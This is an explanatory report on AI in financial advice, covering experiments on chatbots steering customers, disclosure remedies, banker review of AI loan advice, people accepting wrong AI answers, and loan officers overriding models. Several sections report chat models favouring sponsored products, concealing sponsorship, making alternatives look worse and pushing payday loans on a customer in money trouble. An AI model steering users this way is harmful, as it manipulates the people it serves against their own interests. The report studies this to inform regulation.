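Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI system, so the label itself may have helped persuade them. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three experiments with 1,176 people and found that they followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's. Yet most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser, which makes it less likely that the label alone persuades people.

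### Steering in other markets

The Bayreuth experiment used one small model and one kind of product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found similar steering with five larger models. They secretly marked a randomly chosen fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, then had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book through either a search page or a chatbot.

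On the search page, which put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, and only 22% of its users reported noticing any bias. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their success was mainly associated with making the alternatives look worse, through added caveats or short, flat descriptions. A saver who checks each statement about a recommended fund could miss that kind of steering.

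Both the book and fund experiments show influence, but only the fund experiment shows harm. A sponsored book may be just as enjoyable as any other, and readers steered towards one were as likely as other readers to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

In both experiments the researchers ordered the chatbot to steer users. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether encouragement would be enough. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged them, but didn't require them, to favour sponsoring airlines. Given a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

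In another test, the user asked for a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, so these answers would have passed a check for factual accuracy.

The test closest to personal finance involved a customer in serious money trouble. The instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans, while the other nine models in this test did so at least 60% of the time. All these models are about a year old. Because the customers were fictional, the results show what a company could get a model to do with a mild instruction, but not how many people would take the loan.

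### Whether disclosure protects people

Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, failed in the Bayreuth experiment, but the disclosure gave little detail. Investors learned that the participant playing their bank would receive a bonus, "the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider", but not which fund paid the bonus or that the chatbot had instructions to promote that fund. Even a suspicious investor therefore couldn't tell which fund to be wary of. The experiment also can't rule out a modest benefit, because within its margin of error the disclosure could have undone up to about nine points of the 29-point harm.

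Salvi and colleagues disclosed more, warning one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelling each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the label, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly two in three people failed to identify afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted, so they may not have taken in the labels. People may also have had no reason to avoid a sponsored book they liked, whereas a saver always has a reason to avoid a dominated fund.

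A fuller disclosure worked better in a study of political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured their support before and after on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

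Warnings about a chatbot's general tendencies seem to do less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but left them about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. Asking savers whether they trust a bank's chatbot would therefore be a poor test of whether a warning protects them.

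These results suggest that a useful notice would tell customers what the bank has instructed its chatbot to recommend. None of these studies tested such a notice on a financial choice, and in politics about half the persuasive effect remained despite the notice. A notice could also make people discount good advice, because knowing which fund the bank favours doesn't tell them whether that fund is better. If a notice halved the chatbot's influence in the Bayreuth experiment, the harm from promoting the worse fund would fall from 29 points to about 15, but the benefit from promoting the better one would fall from 24 points to 12.

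### Checking the recommendation itself

Greubel and colleagues want regulators to focus on what the chatbot recommends. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has generally required providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but that kind of notice made no difference in the political experiment. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, goes further where it applies. Firms must act in the client's best interests and may not give staff incentives to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. The researchers argue that a similar limit should apply to programming an AI system to favour a product. In the US, brokers can't meet their duty to retail customers through disclosure alone, and firms have already paid penalties over undisclosed conflicts of interest.

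The paper's most specific proposal is a dominance screen. If two available products offer equivalent benefits and one never pays more than the other after fees, a firm shouldn't recommend the worse one unless it documents a reason particular to the client. GPT-5 mini's 99% score suggests such a check could be cheap, at least for funds this simple. Firms would have to run it for each customer, though, because neither fund in the experiment was worse for everyone.

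The screen would protect people much better than the Bayreuth disclosure did, because it doesn't depend on the customer spotting the problem. But it covers only near-identical products, so a bank could still steer customers to an expensive fund that tracks a slightly different index. It also couldn't stop a chatbot from recommending too much or too little risk, and risk is what the advice changed in the Korean experiment.

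The researchers also suggest using low customer satisfaction to trigger an audit, but this looks less promising because a firm that waited for unhappy customers would miss most of the bad advice. Investors whom the neutral chatbot had pushed towards the worse fund rated its advice 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for those it had pushed towards the better one.

Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers, told the University of Bayreuth that providers should be required to keep AI advice in line with customers' interests, supported by monitoring and audits. Auditors would need to test the recommendations as well as read the instructions. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, with rates often above 90%.

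### What virtual funds leave out

Under the payoff formula, choosing the wrong fund cost investors in the Bayreuth experiment less than 9p on average, whatever amount they had invested, so careful checking was hardly worth the effort. People might check the fees on a pension more carefully, but real management fees usually recur every year, so a mistake would cost far more over a working life.

The setting also removed some of the usual protections. Everyone with an adviser had to send at least one message, including people who would normally ignore a bank's chatbot. The funds were fictional, so there were no reviews or comparison sites to consult. Half of the investors were under 30 and about two-thirds had a degree, so they poorly represent people approaching retirement. Each investor made a single choice in a session of about 14 minutes, which is too short to show whether customers grow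 more wary of a biased chatbot over time or come to depend on it.

The researchers also ran the groups on different days, so the mix of people varied. For example, 54% of the investors with lay advisers came from Europe, compared with 45% of those with the bank's chatbot. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but it can't remove differences that nobody measured. The comparison between promoting the better and the worse fund is more reliable, because a random draw within each group decided which fund was promoted.

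## A savings bank experiment on AI advice checked by a banker

A bank can have an employee check each AI recommendation and decide what the customer sees. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this arrangement at two branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks in autumn 2021. They first measured how bankers changed an AI model's advice, and then whether customers followed the checked advice more readily than advice from the model alone.

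The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers used real loans from a website that matches borrowers with individual lenders, and they already knew which borrowers had repaid. In the experiment, an investor earned interest if the borrower repaid and lost everything if the borrower defaulted.

### What the bankers changed

The model was a neural network trained on more than a million past loans. It predicted defaults from seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income, and was right for 73% of loans outside its training data. It rated each loan's risk on a seven-step scale and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

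Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. For each loan, they gave a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the model's risk rating and could revise their answers. The researchers withheld the model's recommendation so that the bankers would think about the risk instead of accepting a yes or no. To reward accuracy, they picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

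The bankers' recommendations matched the model's just under 60% of the time before they saw its rating and 70% of the time afterwards. Their final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could be due to chance.

When a banker and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. A loss of 3 points from 30 disagreements per 100 recommendations means about 13 or 14 of the bankers' changes were corrections and 16 or 17 were new errors. That is close to the break-even point of one correction for every new error.

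Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say didn't make the advice worse. But with only 27 bankers, the margin of error runs from roughly 8 points worse to 2 points better, so the bankers could have done moderate harm and are unlikely to have helped much. The bankers also had to form their own view before seeing the software's answer, and reviewers who see it straight away may do worse.

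### How customers responded

Research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting the branches, and 130 gave usable answers. For each of ten loans, customers received €100 and chose whether to invest or keep it. They decided once on their own and again after seeing a risk rating and a recommendation. Everyone earned €10 for taking part, and 20 lottery winners also received the payoff from one of their decisions, an average of about €108.

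A random draw determined how the researchers described the advice.

| Stated source | Customers | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 45 | The model |
| A banker working with AI | 42 | The bankers' most common final advice on each loan |
| A banker | 43 | The same bankers' advice, with the AI's role hidden |

The model and the bankers gave identical ratings and recommendations for four of the ten loans, so these loans isolate the effect of how the advice was described. In the AI group, 68.9% of customers' choices on these loans matched the advice before they saw it and 68.3% did afterwards, so the advice made almost no net difference. In the group told about a banker working with AI, the share rose from 65.5% to 79.2%.

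Across all ten loans, Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 15.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 6 to 25. The effect was 21.3 points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier than moderate and 9.4 points for the others, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. The margins of error for these two estimates overlap considerably, so the difference between them is less certain than the overall effect.

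Customers who knew that the banker had used AI followed the advice about as often as those who were told only about a banker. They were 5.4 points less likely to agree with it, but this difference could also be due to chance. The AI's involvement didn't clearly put customers off, and they showed no sign of valuing a banker working with AI more than a banker alone.

Both groups with a banker also read that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them, while the AI group read no such assurance. Some of the 15.5 points may come from this difference.

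### What the extra trust was worth

By the paper's estimate, payoffs were 45% higher in the group with a banker and AI than in the AI group, with the gain coming from the riskier loans. The researchers analysed the logarithm of each payoff plus one, so this doesn't mean that customers made 45% more euros. On this scale, a total loss counts far more than a missed profit. Going from €0 to €100 adds 4.6, while going from €100 to €200 adds less than 0.7. Changing 8% of decisions from a total loss to keeping the €100 would be enough to produce the 45% estimate, but would raise the average payoff by only €8.

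Yang and colleagues list each loan's interest rate, length and outcome, so readers can calculate what different approaches would have paid in euros. The two rows for customers' choices show the researchers' own averages across all three groups.

| Approach | Average payoff per €100 |
|---|---|
| Never investing | €100 |
| Following the AI's advice exactly | €107 |
| Following the bankers' advice exactly | €111 |
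| Customers' final choices | €111 |
| Investing in all ten loans | €112 |
| Customers' first choices, before any advice | €115 |

On average, customers' choices were worth about €4 less after the advice than before it. The model and the bankers each judged seven of the ten loans correctly. But seven of the ten borrowers repaid, so someone who invested in every loan would have been right just as often. Both advisers warned against the first loan, which would have turned €100 into €231.

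The bankers changed two of the model's recommendations, correcting one error and introducing another. Their advice was worth slightly more than the model's because the correction happened to involve the more profitable loan.

The advice did reduce the risk of heavy losses. Someone who followed either adviser exactly would have lost their money on one loan, while someone who invested in every loan would have lost it on three. A cautious customer might reasonably prefer the lower risk. Ten loans are too few to show how good the advice is in general. Still, the experiment is weak evidence that trusting the banker made customers richer.

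### Reassurance or a belief in better advice

To find out why the banker made a difference, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2024 with 100 German-speaking people and included 87 of them in the analysis. Participants all saw the same ten loans and the same advice. The researchers told them that the advice was right about 70% of the time and came either from an AI system or from a banker with access to one.

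The banker's involvement raised agreement by 7.1 points, less than half the effect in the branches, though the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Before hearing the 70% figure, participants expected a banker with AI to be right 76% of the time, AI alone 69% and a banker alone 65%. Adjusting for these expectations barely changed the banker's effect.

Participants also rated how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser, a measure the researchers call emotional trust. Among people who had been unsure about their first choices, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, which was associated with about 4 points more agreement with the advice. More confident people showed no such effect. Uncertainty didn't detectably change how the banker affected trust in the adviser's expertise. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker persuades people mainly by reassuring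 them.

The trust ratings give only limited support for that conclusion. Adjusting for emotional trust reduced the banker's average effect from 7.1 points to 5.9, so emotional trust accounted for about a sixth of it. On average, the banker raised emotional trust and trust in the adviser's expertise by about the same amount, and neither increase was statistically significant. Participants also gave their ratings after making their decisions, so those who had followed the advice may have said they felt comfortable in order to justify their choice. The banker still had an effect after people learned that both sources were equally accurate, which is better evidence for reassurance.

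Research on couples has found something similar. In a study described in PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*, people preferred investment advice from their partners to advice from AI, mainly because they felt their partners cared about their financial well-being. They accepted a partner's advice about as readily whether or not the partner had used AI. Giving the AI adviser a name also made people more willing to accept its advice, although a name is not evidence of the advice's quality.

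Most of the online participants held themselves responsible for their decision, even when a banker had guided them. Only 17% thought the adviser bore any responsibility, and the banker's involvement didn't detectably change this. There is therefore little evidence that having someone to share the blame was another source of comfort.

### When reassurance does harm

If a banker reassures customers without improving the advice, they will follow more bad recommendations as well as more good ones. Suppose customers disagree with 100 recommendations, and the banker's involvement persuades them to accept 20 they would otherwise have rejected. If the adviser is right in 60% of such disagreements, 12 decisions improve and 8 get worse, and if it is right in only 40%, those numbers are reversed. The extra trust leads to better decisions only when the adviser is right more often than the customers who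 disagree.

Yang and colleagues recognise this danger and say firms should keep monitoring the quality of the combined advice. They argue that many people ignore AI advice that would help them, and that a banker's presence can overcome this reluctance. The argument is most convincing for savers whose current choices are poor, such as those who keep all their long-term savings in cash.

They also suggest that the extra trust could justify the cost of employing bankers even if the bankers don't improve the advice. That may be good business, but it gives the bank little reason to check the advice thoroughly, because customers would be reassured either way.

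The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) tested whether people also follow bad advice from a human using AI. The Commission, which regulates investment firms in the province, asked 7,771 Canadians to divide a hypothetical $20,000 among shares, bonds and cash. Most received a suggestion from a person, an AI tool, or a person using an AI tool. Some suggestions were deliberately unsuitable, such as telling a cautious investor to put 75% into shares.

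Cautious investors put 35% into shares with no advice, 28% when the advice was to hold 20%, and 45% when it was to hold 75%. The 55-point difference between the two suggestions produced a 17-point difference in what people chose, a pass-through of 0.31. For the other two types of investor, pass-through was 0.30 and 0.20. All three figures are below the 0.37 in the Korean experiment. They are also less reliable, because the groups with sound and unsound advice took part about three months apart.

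Participants stayed closest to the suggestion when it came from Alex using AI, deviating 8.9% less than when it came from Alex alone. This result narrowly missed the strict significance threshold that the Ontario Securities Commission had set to account for multiple comparisons. The source's influence didn't detectably depend on whether the advice was sound. Participants reported slightly less trust in unsound suggestions that involved AI than in Alex's sound suggestions, but didn't report less trust in unsound ones from Alex alone. However, they deviated from unsound advice by a similar amount whatever its source.

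### Why other studies find more trust in AI

"Algorithm aversion" is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as a person's, and "algorithm appreciation" is the opposite preference. The German customers showed signs of aversion. The Canadians showed neither, following Alex and Kai about equally. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, participants followed ChatGPT more often than a professional and were more satisfied with its advice, and in the Bayreuth experiment a chatbot was more persuasive than lay advisers. In the University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024), by contrast, people were less likely to follow advice if they knew that AI had helped produce it, even when a human expert was also involved.

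The difference in tasks probably explains some of the disagreement. The bank customers could lose their whole €100 if a single borrower defaulted, and the banker mattered most for the riskier loans. The Canadians divided imaginary money among shares, bonds and cash, which is less worrying, so they may have needed less reassurance.

Some tasks also require people to reveal things they would rather hide. MIT IDE reports that in research by Eric So of MIT and two colleagues, participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI. But they were less willing to tell a human adviser about money troubles caused by frivolous spending than about those caused by a medical emergency. AI advisers have an advantage there because people don't expect them to judge. The German customers didn't have to admit any financial mistakes, so the experiment didn't cover a situation in which a banker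 might put people off.

The wording of the advice matters as well as its stated source. To separate the two, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote the same recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. They attached a correct source label, a false one or none, and asked 285 US adults to rate the advice. Compared with no label, an expert label raised people's stated willingness to follow the advice by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while an AI label made no significant difference.

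When participants compared all three versions, 47% ranked the planner's style first and 24% the AI's. The planner's style was just as popular among people who saw no labels, and only 7% of all participants said the source influenced their ranking. An AI system can easily imitate this style, so it could gain some of a professional's credibility without any professional checking its advice. However, Kapadia and colleagues measured what people said they would do, with no money at stake.

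The bank customers saw only a risk rating and a yes-or-no recommendation, so they had little besides the stated source by which to judge the advice. People who can read an AI's advice in full may judge it differently. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle argues that people prefer to choose a human adviser because they are uncertain about AI's abilities, and that this uncertainty disappears once they see its recommendations.

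Timing may matter too. Yang and colleagues ran the branch experiment a year before ChatGPT's release, when few customers would have used anything like it. The effect was smaller in their 2024 experiment, perhaps because people had grown more comfortable with AI. The University of Auckland's finding that people who knew more about AI were more open to its advice fits this explanation. But the 2024 participants were also younger and took part online, and the new descriptions no longer mentioned the banker's commission, any of which could also explain the smaller effect.

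Merkle found that participants' preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when they saw interim results on their investments, because the results distracted them from the quality of the advice. Real clients can watch their balances rise and fall for years, so their response to an adviser in a single session may not reliably predict whom they will trust after a bad year.

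## Experiments on people who accept wrong AI answers

The German bankers had to judge each loan before they saw the AI model's rating. Most people who use AI at work can ask it first and then decide how carefully to check the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with that freedom. In three experiments, they gave participants reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that, without the participants' knowledge, was wrong about half the time.

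The seven puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People could ignore the assistant, and they typed in the final answer themselves. The model's age matters little because the researchers dictated its answers.

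| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they gave the assistant's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

The 80% figure exaggerates the harm, because people working alone also got more than half the questions wrong, and the assistant's wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes people who never opened the chat. If the assistant had no effect on them, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points among those who consulted it. The later experiments support that assumption, since people who used the assistant at most once scored about the same as people without one.

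The assistant helped on average, even though half of its answers were wrong. People with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those without it. On these figures, access would have helped as long as the assistant was right more than 36% of the time. The threshold would be much higher for an expert who rarely makes mistakes when working alone.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100. In the third experiment, which measured confidence question by question, people were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. This is a problem for any firm that expects staff to pass doubtful cases to a supervisor, because staff may not doubt the assistant's wrong answers.

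### Surrender and sensible delegation

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own judgement. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the result. For example, an adviser is offloading if they have software estimate how far a portfolio could fall and then consider whether the client could live with that loss. An adviser who forwards the portfolio the software recommends without thinking about the client has surrendered, even if the portfolio happens to be suitable. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational when the system is better than the person.

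Across the three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and gave the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong one 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count the 73% as surrender and the 20% as offloading. But the final answer doesn't show how a person reached it. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the assistant give the same answer would count as having surrendered, so the 73% probably includes some people who reasoned for themselves.

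The third experiment tested whether people would check more carefully if they had a reason to. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

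They still accepted most of the wrong answers. Because everyone in this group got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Powell points out in *Cognitive surrender* that feedback on real investment decisions can take years.

### Finance staff

Lending provides some of the best evidence on how professionals use model output, because most loans eventually show whether the decision was good. The older studies mostly found that staff kept their own views. Carter and Hersh worked with a large bank in 2020 on predicting loan performance, and found that most managers didn't change their beliefs when they saw an algorithm's insights. Harding and Vasconcelos report that result in *Managers Versus Machines* (2022), along with their own study of 37,449 credit ratings at a large US bank. Managers there often changed a scoring model's rating, usually towards higher risk.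 Too few borrowers defaulted to show whether the managers were right.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomised experiment with 428 companies that sold goods on credit. All received credit limits recommended by a model, and half also got a slider for adjusting the limits. The slider improved credit risk overall, but the gain came only from private borrowers with no public accounts and no social media presence, for whom the model had the least information. Where lenders were competing hard for a borrower, the slider made credit risk worse but also increased sales.

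*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses overrode an AI model very often and gained little by it. The model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms, then a loan officer interviews the applicant and makes the final decision. The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

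The officers' decisions were more profitable than the model's recommendations in 52% of cases, but their average profit was lower by about 0.5% of the amount lent. They did better when they used information that was hard to put into a model, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why someone was suing the business. These comparisons leave out every application the officers rejected, so they don't count any bad loans the officers prevented. The high override rate was partly intentional, since the company had brought loan officers back in 2023 because the model was turning down too many applicants.

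AI seems to have made investment analysts' earnings forecasts less accurate. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied what happened after the data company FactSet added an AI research tool to its service in December 2023. They compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, in a sample of 46,853 (a report on two companies counts twice). After the change, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources and came out faster, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate by 0.157 standard deviations relative to the others.

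The fall was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. When the researchers gave the information in the reports to a machine-learning model, its forecasts showed no similar decline. They conclude that the information was still good but busy analysts couldn't process so much of it. However, the researchers could see only which reports cited FactSet, not who had used the AI tool.

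Other research, including a study of Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT, has found that AI makes analysts more accurate. Xue and colleagues suggest that a general chatbot saves analysts' attention by handling routine tasks, while FactSet's tool gave them more material to read.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a task similar to some compliance work, but with online workers instead of finance staff. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They had planted errors in some of the figures. Participants with a more negative view of AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

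That result may not hold for a more accurate system, because more than half of the figures that counted towards people's scores were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers.

Staff therefore make both mistakes, accepting wrong AI advice and rejecting correct advice. But the loan officers overrode the AI far more readily than Shaw and Nave's participants did, probably in part because they had targets to meet and their own information about borrowers. None of these studies secretly gave finance professionals wrong AI answers, so there is still no good estimate of how often professionals would accept them.

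### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake may stop looking closely. An adviser who checks 50 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time will encounter an error about once every two days. This idea is familiar from research on monotonous jobs such as watching radar screens, and it may also apply to traders who dismiss routine alerts.

There is little evidence on whether people become complacent after months of reliable AI output, because errors were common in both of the experiments that planted them. Beck and colleagues showed half of the participants three correct figures first and the other half three wrong ones, but this made no difference to how well they checked the rest. Three figures are probably too few to produce that kind of complacency.

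AI systems can present a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Shaw and Nave think this makes people less wary, but they didn't test it, because every answer their assistant gave came with a confident explanation.

The experiment on emissions figures indirectly supports this. People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A figure that matches the source document looks right even if it is the wrong one to use. Professionals who know the rules should do better, but an adviser could make the same kind of mistake by confirming that a fund's fee is correct without asking whether the fund suits the client.

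**Time pressure.** In the second Wharton experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed the assistant's wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without a limit, so the limit didn't clearly make people more likely to accept wrong answers. But it did make them worse at finding the right answer themselves. When the assistant was wrong, people with the limit rejected its answer and got the question right only 6% of the time, about 12 points less than people without it. Some had probably run out of time.

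Analysts' loss of accuracy had more to do with heavy workloads than with speed. Xue and colleagues found that the loss was no greater in reports published soon after an earnings announcement, which is evidence against the idea that analysts were rushing out AI material without reading it.

Quotas push staff towards whatever the firm counts, which can mean overruling the AI. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value when they had approved fewer loans than their peers, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. The model rejected so many applicants that officers who needed more approvals had to overrule it.

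A firm that counts completed reviews would encourage the opposite, because agreeing is usually quicker. In the emissions experiment, half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other participants did, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was no worse. Advisers might similarly reject fewer recommendations if their software lets them approve one with a single click but requires a written explanation for an override.

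**Loss of skill.** People who rarely make judgements themselves may become worse at checking an AI's. Shaw and Nave cite an observational study in which doctors became worse at unaided colonoscopies after getting used to AI assistance. Powell describes an MIT experiment with 54 people, in which those who had written essays with ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity when they later wrote without it. Critics have questioned this small study's statistics, and brain connectivity does not measure skill.

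None of this evidence comes from finance. But a firm can lose expertise even if no individual loses skill. The Chinese lender relied entirely on its model from 2021 to mid-2023, and the loan officers it then brought in were new hires, not the experts who had made its decisions before.

### Making reviewers better

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output ensures that they form their own view and leaves a record of it. The evidence that this improves decisions is weak. The German bankers worked this way, but no comparison group saw the model's rating first, so that experiment can't show whether the order helped.

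*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an experiment on loan approvals, also had people decide before seeing the AI's answer and describes this as a common set-up in such research. Deciding first may make people rely less on the AI, so these experiments could understate over-reliance in offices where staff see its answer immediately. Deciding first also takes up much of the time that AI is supposed to save, so a firm might reserve it for its riskiest cases and a random sample of the rest.

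Showing reviewers the model's reasons is another option. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators didn't override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override, mainly those where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. The collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad loans, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

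This method works only if people can recognize faulty reasoning. Shaw and Nave's AI assistant gave a reason for every wrong answer, and people usually accepted it.

Firms can also put a few deliberately wrong recommendations in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches them. Because the firm already knows the right answers, it can give feedback immediately instead of waiting years for an investment's results. The third Wharton experiment is the closest test of this method. Participants saw planted errors and learned straight away when they had got a question wrong, and their rate of rejecting wrong answers doubled.

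However, the Wharton participants got feedback on every question and were earning money. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, which makes it more plausible that feedback mattered in the Wharton experiment. But the tasks and bonuses differed too much to settle the question. Even if planted errors don't make reviewers more attentive, the firm could use them to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. It should also include difficult cases that contain no error, or reviewers could score well by rejecting everything unusual. It must also make sure that no planted error reaches a client.

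Many firms could calculate an override rate from records they already keep, but the rate doesn't measure whether the overrides were right. Two reviewers who each override 50 of 1,000 recommendations have the same rate, even if one corrects 40 errors and spoils 10 sound recommendations while the other corrects 10 and spoils 40. The same problem appeared in Lu's experiment, where showing the model's reasons improved the overrides without greatly changing their number.

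An override rate close to zero is a useful warning that people may be approving everything, unless the system is rarely wrong. To learn more, a firm has to check whether the overrides were right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. A few people outperform the model, but there is no established way to identify them in advance.

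Lenders can eventually compare overrides with repayments, although they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This is harder for investment firms because a good recommendation can lose money. They would need experienced colleagues to judge a sample of overrides and approvals, ideally without knowing which were which.

The way firms evaluate reviewers also affects their decisions. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated loan officers. Personal connections with borrowers and end-of-week targets then harmed the officers' decisions less, but complicated applications and tiredness harmed them more, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about. A firm that asks reviewers to be more careful may also have to give them fewer cases.

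### When there is too much to review

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each recommendation can check 160 in an eight-hour day, but software can produce that many in minutes. Banks and insurers raised this kind of problem at meetings in late 2025, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several participants thought they couldn't keep validating models in the traditional way, which relies on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, as generative AI and AI agents spread. The summary also notes that agents challenge the idea of keeping a human in the loop.

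The Bank of England also runs a consortium of financial firms, technology companies and academics. At its February meeting, members noted that human review could become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and start using them in markets as well as in the back office (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). One member said that errors might become hard to detect, and that firms might have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time.

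The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the June meeting record that members also discussed how AI could produce research so quickly that more flawed analysis circulates. They observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, even though this isn't practical everywhere.

These are the opinions of unnamed participants, some of whom would save money if they could do less checking. They gave no figures on how many errors get past reviewers. But their concern fits the evidence that analysts' forecasts got worse when AI gave them more information than they had time to weigh.

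Participants at the roundtables wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting what a system can do. Consortium members suggested exercises that simulate failures, including how a system responds to unexpected data. Such tests can run without a person approving every output, but they cover only the failures that someone thought to simulate. A firm that gives up human approval therefore needs limits that also work for unforeseen problems.

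## Two trading failures under human supervision, at Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software fault. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion of shares. Both firms' systems followed fixed rules for splitting large orders and sending the pieces to exchanges, and neither was AI in the modern sense. The cases are useful because regulators later reconstructed, almost minute by minute, what the software did, what people could see and how they responded.

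Regulators investigate disasters, so these two cases can't show how often people catch such mistakes in time. Both firms also settled, Knight without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the regulators' accounts.

### How Knight brought old code back into use

The fullest account of the Knight failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, received a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled.

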